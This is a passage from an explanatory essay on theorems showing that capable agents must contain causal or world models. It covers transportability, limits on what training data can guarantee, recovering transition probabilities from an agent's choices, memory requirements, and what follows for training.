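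Transportability theory, which Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed, had already examined when such calculations are possible with only part of the causal model. Suppose that a drug helps 80% of young patients and 40% of old ones in a trial with equal numbers of each, or 60% overall. In a city where only 20% of patients are young, it should help

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 48%

Reweighting the trial results by age gives the right answer for the city if the city differs from the trial only in its patients' ages. If the drug also works differently within each age group there, no reweighting will give the right answer. The theory determines which effects can be carried over to a new setting, given a causal graph, the available data and the places where the two settings may differ.

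According to Richens and Everitt, this theory could not settle whether agents need causal models, because it applies when all the assumptions are about causal structure. Neural networks have many other inductive biases, some of which might have been enough for good decisions without causal knowledge. The 2024 theorem rules this out for its class of shifts, whatever the agent's design or training.

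### A limit on what training data can guarantee

The theorem also limits what any training method can achieve. If a method could use a set of training data to produce an agent that copes with all these shifts, an observer could recover the causal model from the agent, so the data must have been enough to identify that model. Richens and Everitt conclude that solving a transfer problem of this kind requires solving a causal discovery problem.

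A small example shows the consequence. An agent sees X and has to guess Y, again for one point. The training data consist of 1,000 cases:

| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 600 | 100 |
| X = 0 | 100 | 200 |

The best rule is to guess that Y equals X. These data would be equally likely whether X caused Y or Y caused X. Suppose that in deployment someone sets X to 0 in every case, and the agent knows this.

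| | X causes Y | Y causes X |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that Y = 1 after X is set to 0 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Best guess | 0 | 1 |
| Average loss from the other guess | 0.33 | 0.40 |

A training method receives the same data whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so it cannot reliably produce a different agent in each world. An agent that always guesses 0 loses 0.40 points per case if Y causes X, and one that always guesses 1 loses 0.33 if X causes Y. Guessing 1 with probability 6/11 limits the average loss to 0.18 in both worlds, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

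Other information can show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Suppose the deployment data record only X and include some cases in which Y was set to 0. X should equal 1 in a third of these cases if Y causes X, but in 70% if X causes Y. An agent that can set X or Y itself during training can also find the direction. Otherwise, the direction has to come from an assumption, such as a restriction on the form of the mechanisms or a designer's knowledge that diseases cause symptoms, not the reverse. Such an assumption works only if it is true, as Montagna and colleagues found when they tested their networks on mechanisms absent from training.

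This limits what can be guaranteed, not how well a particular agent can do. An agent whose inductive bias happens to favour the right direction will do well, just as some CoinRun agents might have learned to seek the coin even though running to the end earned the same reward. An agent may also do well if it never meets a shift that distinguishes the two possibilities.

### Many goals in one environment

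An agent might instead face new goals while its environment stays the same. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could simply react to what it senses. Richens and colleagues asked whether such an agent could pursue many different goals without learning what its actions do.

The environment has a finite number of states and actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent sees the state and can eventually get from any state to any other. It always makes the same choice in the same situation. A goal is a series of subgoals, such as reaching the workshop and then turning on a machine, or a choice between several series. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest series. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the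 highest achievable probability, where δ is the failure rate.

An observer can then use the agent's choices to estimate every transition probability, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a transition with P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 51, the bound is √(0.5 / 45), or about 0.105. At a depth of 201, it is about 0.053. An agent with a failure rate of 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, also satisfies the 0.105 bound if it can handle goals of depth 451.

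The proof again uses choices between two alternatives. Suppose that pushing a certain door opens it with probability 0.7. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can press a red button first and then find that the door opens at most k times in 20 pushes, or press a blue button first and then find that it opens more than k times. The agent's first action commits it to one of these. The door opens 13 or fewer times with probability 39%, and 14 or fewer times with probability 58%, so the best agent presses blue when k is 13 and red when k is 14. From this switch, the observer can conclude that the door opens about 14 times in 20.

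The bound is weak for rare events. If P is 0.01, with the other numbers as in the first case, the error may be as large as 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the conditions without knowing that a rare accident is possible. The theorem also does not hold for agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues prove that even the best policy for such goals puts no useful limit on the transition probabilities.

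They also tested a simplified version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals at every depth tested, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. This result is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and its states were fully visible.

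### Why new conditions demand more than new goals

The model in the 2025 theorem is less detailed than the one in the 2024 theorem. Suppose that when an agent presses a switch, there is an 80% chance that a lamp comes on and a meter reads high, and a 20% chance that neither happens. These probabilities are all the agent needs to know to pursue any goal involving the lamp and the meter. It does not need to know whether the meter responds to the lamp's light or to current from the switch.

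That difference matters once someone else intervenes. If a person removes the bulb, the meter will stay low if it responds to the light, but will still read high 80% of the time if it responds to the current. An agent that copes with every local intervention has to know which one the meter responds to. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new conditions requires strictly more knowledge of the environment than pursuing new goals within it.

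The transition probabilities contain some causal knowledge, since an action is an intervention. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that this knowledge does not extend to counterfactual questions. Suppose each of two buttons opens a door half the time. A hidden coin toss might decide whether both buttons work or neither does, or it might decide which one of the two works. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases. But if an agent pressed the first button and it failed, the second would also have failed if the buttons work or fail together, and would have worked if the coin picks one of them.

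### Decisions that affect the environment

The assumption that decisions do not affect the environment excludes most of the agents discussed so far. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it, because it mainly simplified their proofs. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) describes a way to remove it for an agent that makes the best decision under every shift.

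In the paper's simplest example, the agent's decision affects X, and the observer wants to know whether X affects Y. The agent earns a point if its decision matches Y. (The paper describes a different payoff, but its calculations use this one.) Setting X from outside removes the decision's influence on it, so the earlier method works. With X set to 0, the agent switches its decision from 0 to 1 when the probability of forcing Y to 1 reaches 2/7, which implies that Y equals 0 with probability 0.7 when it isn't forced. With X set to 1, the same method gives a probability of 0.1 that Y equals 0. Since the two probabilities differ, X affects Y.

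An observer can also use the algorithm on one adaptable agent to recover a causal model that several agents share, and could then calculate the best policies for the others. But the observer must already know which variables are immediately connected to the agent's decision. The algorithm also does not recover the probabilities for variables that the decision affects directly, so it leaves out the immediate effects of an agent's own actions in the world. In the example, it reveals how X affects Y but not how the decision affects X.

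### Agents that choose at random

The 2025 theorem assumes an agent that never acts at random, but many trained agents do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that acting at random does not let an agent succeed without learning how the environment works, provided that its failure rate is below one half. The proof needs this condition because an agent that chooses between two alternatives by tossing a coin always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices reveal nothing about how the environment works.

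The guarantee is weaker for random policies. With the same numbers as before (P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a goal depth of 51), the error may be as large as 0.19 instead of 0.105.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that do not act at random. For the door that opens 70% of the time, the probability is 0.34 for three openings in a row, 0.30 for one failure, and 0.24 for four openings in a row. The best agent therefore aims for three openings rather than one failure, but for one failure rather than four openings. These two choices alone show that the door opens between 68% and 72% of the time. This argument requires the agent to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

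Nayebi relaxes the requirement in another way: the agent's regret only has to be low on average over a set of test goals, so it may do badly on some of them. The resulting guarantee also covers only the average error, so an agent could meet it and still be badly wrong about one transition, which might be the one that matters most in deployment.

### Hidden states and the need for memory

Most agents cannot see everything that matters. Cifuentes proves that the result for random policies still holds when the agent sees only part of the state, or even nothing. This depends on defining the goals in terms of the true states, so that the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. For the goals in the proof, the agent only has to know which of two alternatives is more likely. It can then do as well as possible by choosing that one and moving at random, because there is no penalty for taking a long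 time. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, an agent that observed nothing would not need to know how the hidden states change.

Nayebi therefore considers bets on future observations. Bets at many different odds reveal the probability an agent assigns to an event, much as varying q did in the first example. Bets at even odds alone are not enough, because an agent would bet the same way on an event with a probability of 0.6 as on one with a probability of 0.9.

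The same approach shows when an agent needs memory. Nayebi proves that if two situations look identical now but their histories clearly call for opposite bets, an agent with low enough regret must remember what distinguishes them. The coin predictor also needed memory to tell two kinds of coin apart.

The assumption that the agent knows which shift has occurred usually fails in deployment, where the agent has to work this out. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* that if two conditions require different actions in the same state, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must store something that distinguishes them. They tested this in ForkWorld, a grid in which a corridor leads to a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the upper or lower end, but in half the episodes the controls for "up" and "down" are swapped, and the agent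 has to discover this by moving.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Remembers the last three steps | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions and past actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network that also knows this | 78% |

When the agents first reached the fork, their internal activity did not indicate whether the controls were swapped, since they had not yet tried them. By later visits, a simple classifier could determine whether the controls were swapped from the activity of the agents with memory at least 97% of the time. Its accuracy remained at chance for the agent without memory.

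The recurrent network in the last row had all the information it needed from the start but still failed in 22% of cases. The agent without memory also did much worse than the 50% it could have achieved by always choosing one direction, because it often hesitated at the fork or went back. The theorem explains why an agent without memory cannot do well in both conditions, but the rest of its failure came from training.

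Yamin and colleagues also prove that an observer can recover the local effects of actions from an agent's memory if that memory is enough to predict the value of every action for a range of test goals. This condition already assumes much of the result, because for some of those goals, predicting an action's value amounts to predicting what will happen next.

### The objection that no agent is good at everything

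All these results become less relevant if no real agent meets their conditions. This is a serious problem for the 2025 theorem. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an agent has no memory, never randomizes its actions and is less than optimal, no limit below 100% on its failure rate holds for goals of every depth. Small shortfalls can multiply, so an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to complete each stage is only 37% as likely to complete 100 stages in a row, and less than 1% as likely to complete 500.

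The 2025 theorem does not require success at every depth, so it can still apply to such an agent up to some depth. But the goals the agent handles worst determine its failure rate, even if they are unrelated to the task. Lu and colleagues propose checking individual transitions instead. They use goals for which the best possible chance of success depends on only one transition probability, so mistakes elsewhere do not affect the guarantee. For P = 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and n = 51, the error is at most 0.043.

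The algorithm needs the true probability of the transition as an input. It can therefore check whether an agent understands a step that engineers have already measured, such as a robot's grip on a particular part, but it cannot use the agent to discover something unknown.

Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, also argue for partial models. They prove that agents that can carry out a set of instructions in ordinary language, across a range of tasks, must have a model that predicts the results of the relevant actions. A robot that can pick up blocks on request needs to know what happens when it closes its gripper around a block, but not what happens when it closes the gripper across the room. Leaving out such cases makes planning faster, but in a simulated block-stacking task, mistakes about which actions were relevant made planning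 fail badly even when the robot had a perfect simulator.

The 2024 theorem is open to a similar objection, because it assumes low regret under interventions on every relevant variable and real agents meet only some of these interventions. For example, an agent that copes with every change in how often Y equals 1 must know the 0.7 in the first example, but does not need to know anything about X. Richens and Everitt expect agents that cope with fewer shifts to still have some causal knowledge, although their theorem does not determine how much.

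### Does the agent have the model?

The theorems show that an observer can calculate a model from an agent's policy. Richens and colleagues point out that this does not prove that the agent contains anything resembling a graph or uses a model to plan.

An agent for the first example could consist of a single rule: guess 1 if q is below 2/7, and otherwise guess 0. An observer can calculate the 0.7 from this rule, but the agent neither stores nor uses that number. If the payoff for guessing 0 rises to three points, the agent will keep using the old rule, although someone who had calculated the 0.7 could work out the new one. The agent has the information in a form that serves only one purpose. The network that predicted orbits without the law of gravity had a related weakness, since its accurate predictions were little help in calculating forces.

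A defender of the theorems can reply that this rule is possible only because the example is so small. With many variables, there are too many possible shifts for any agent to store a separate rule for each. It would have to calculate its decisions from something more compact, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. This is a plausible argument about efficient networks, but it is not part of the proofs, which set no limit on an agent's size.

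Some agents, such as DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, have a world model built in by their designers, and the model that an observer extracts from the agent's behaviour can also differ from the built-in one. The theorems apply to the agent's behaviour as a whole, so errors in the built-in model would not necessarily show up if other parts of the agent made up for them. An agent may also know more than its choices reveal, for instance if it predicts well but plans badly.

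### What follows for training

The theorems state what must be true of an agent that already copes with a large class of changes. They do not guarantee that training on enough environments will produce a causal model. Such training rewards an agent for learning one, as Richens and Everitt point out, but the agent may still not learn it. Even if the training data identify the model, the network may be too small, or training may stop at a policy that works well enough in the environments it covers.

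The theorems are more informative when read in reverse. If an agent's decisions do not fit an accurate causal model of its environment, it must do badly under some local change, however well it has done in tests. An engineer who knows the true probabilities in part of a system can look for such errors by giving the agent descriptions of hypothetical changes and recording what it would do. This is easier than making the changes, but it works only if the agent can take in the descriptions and would act the same way if the changes really happened.
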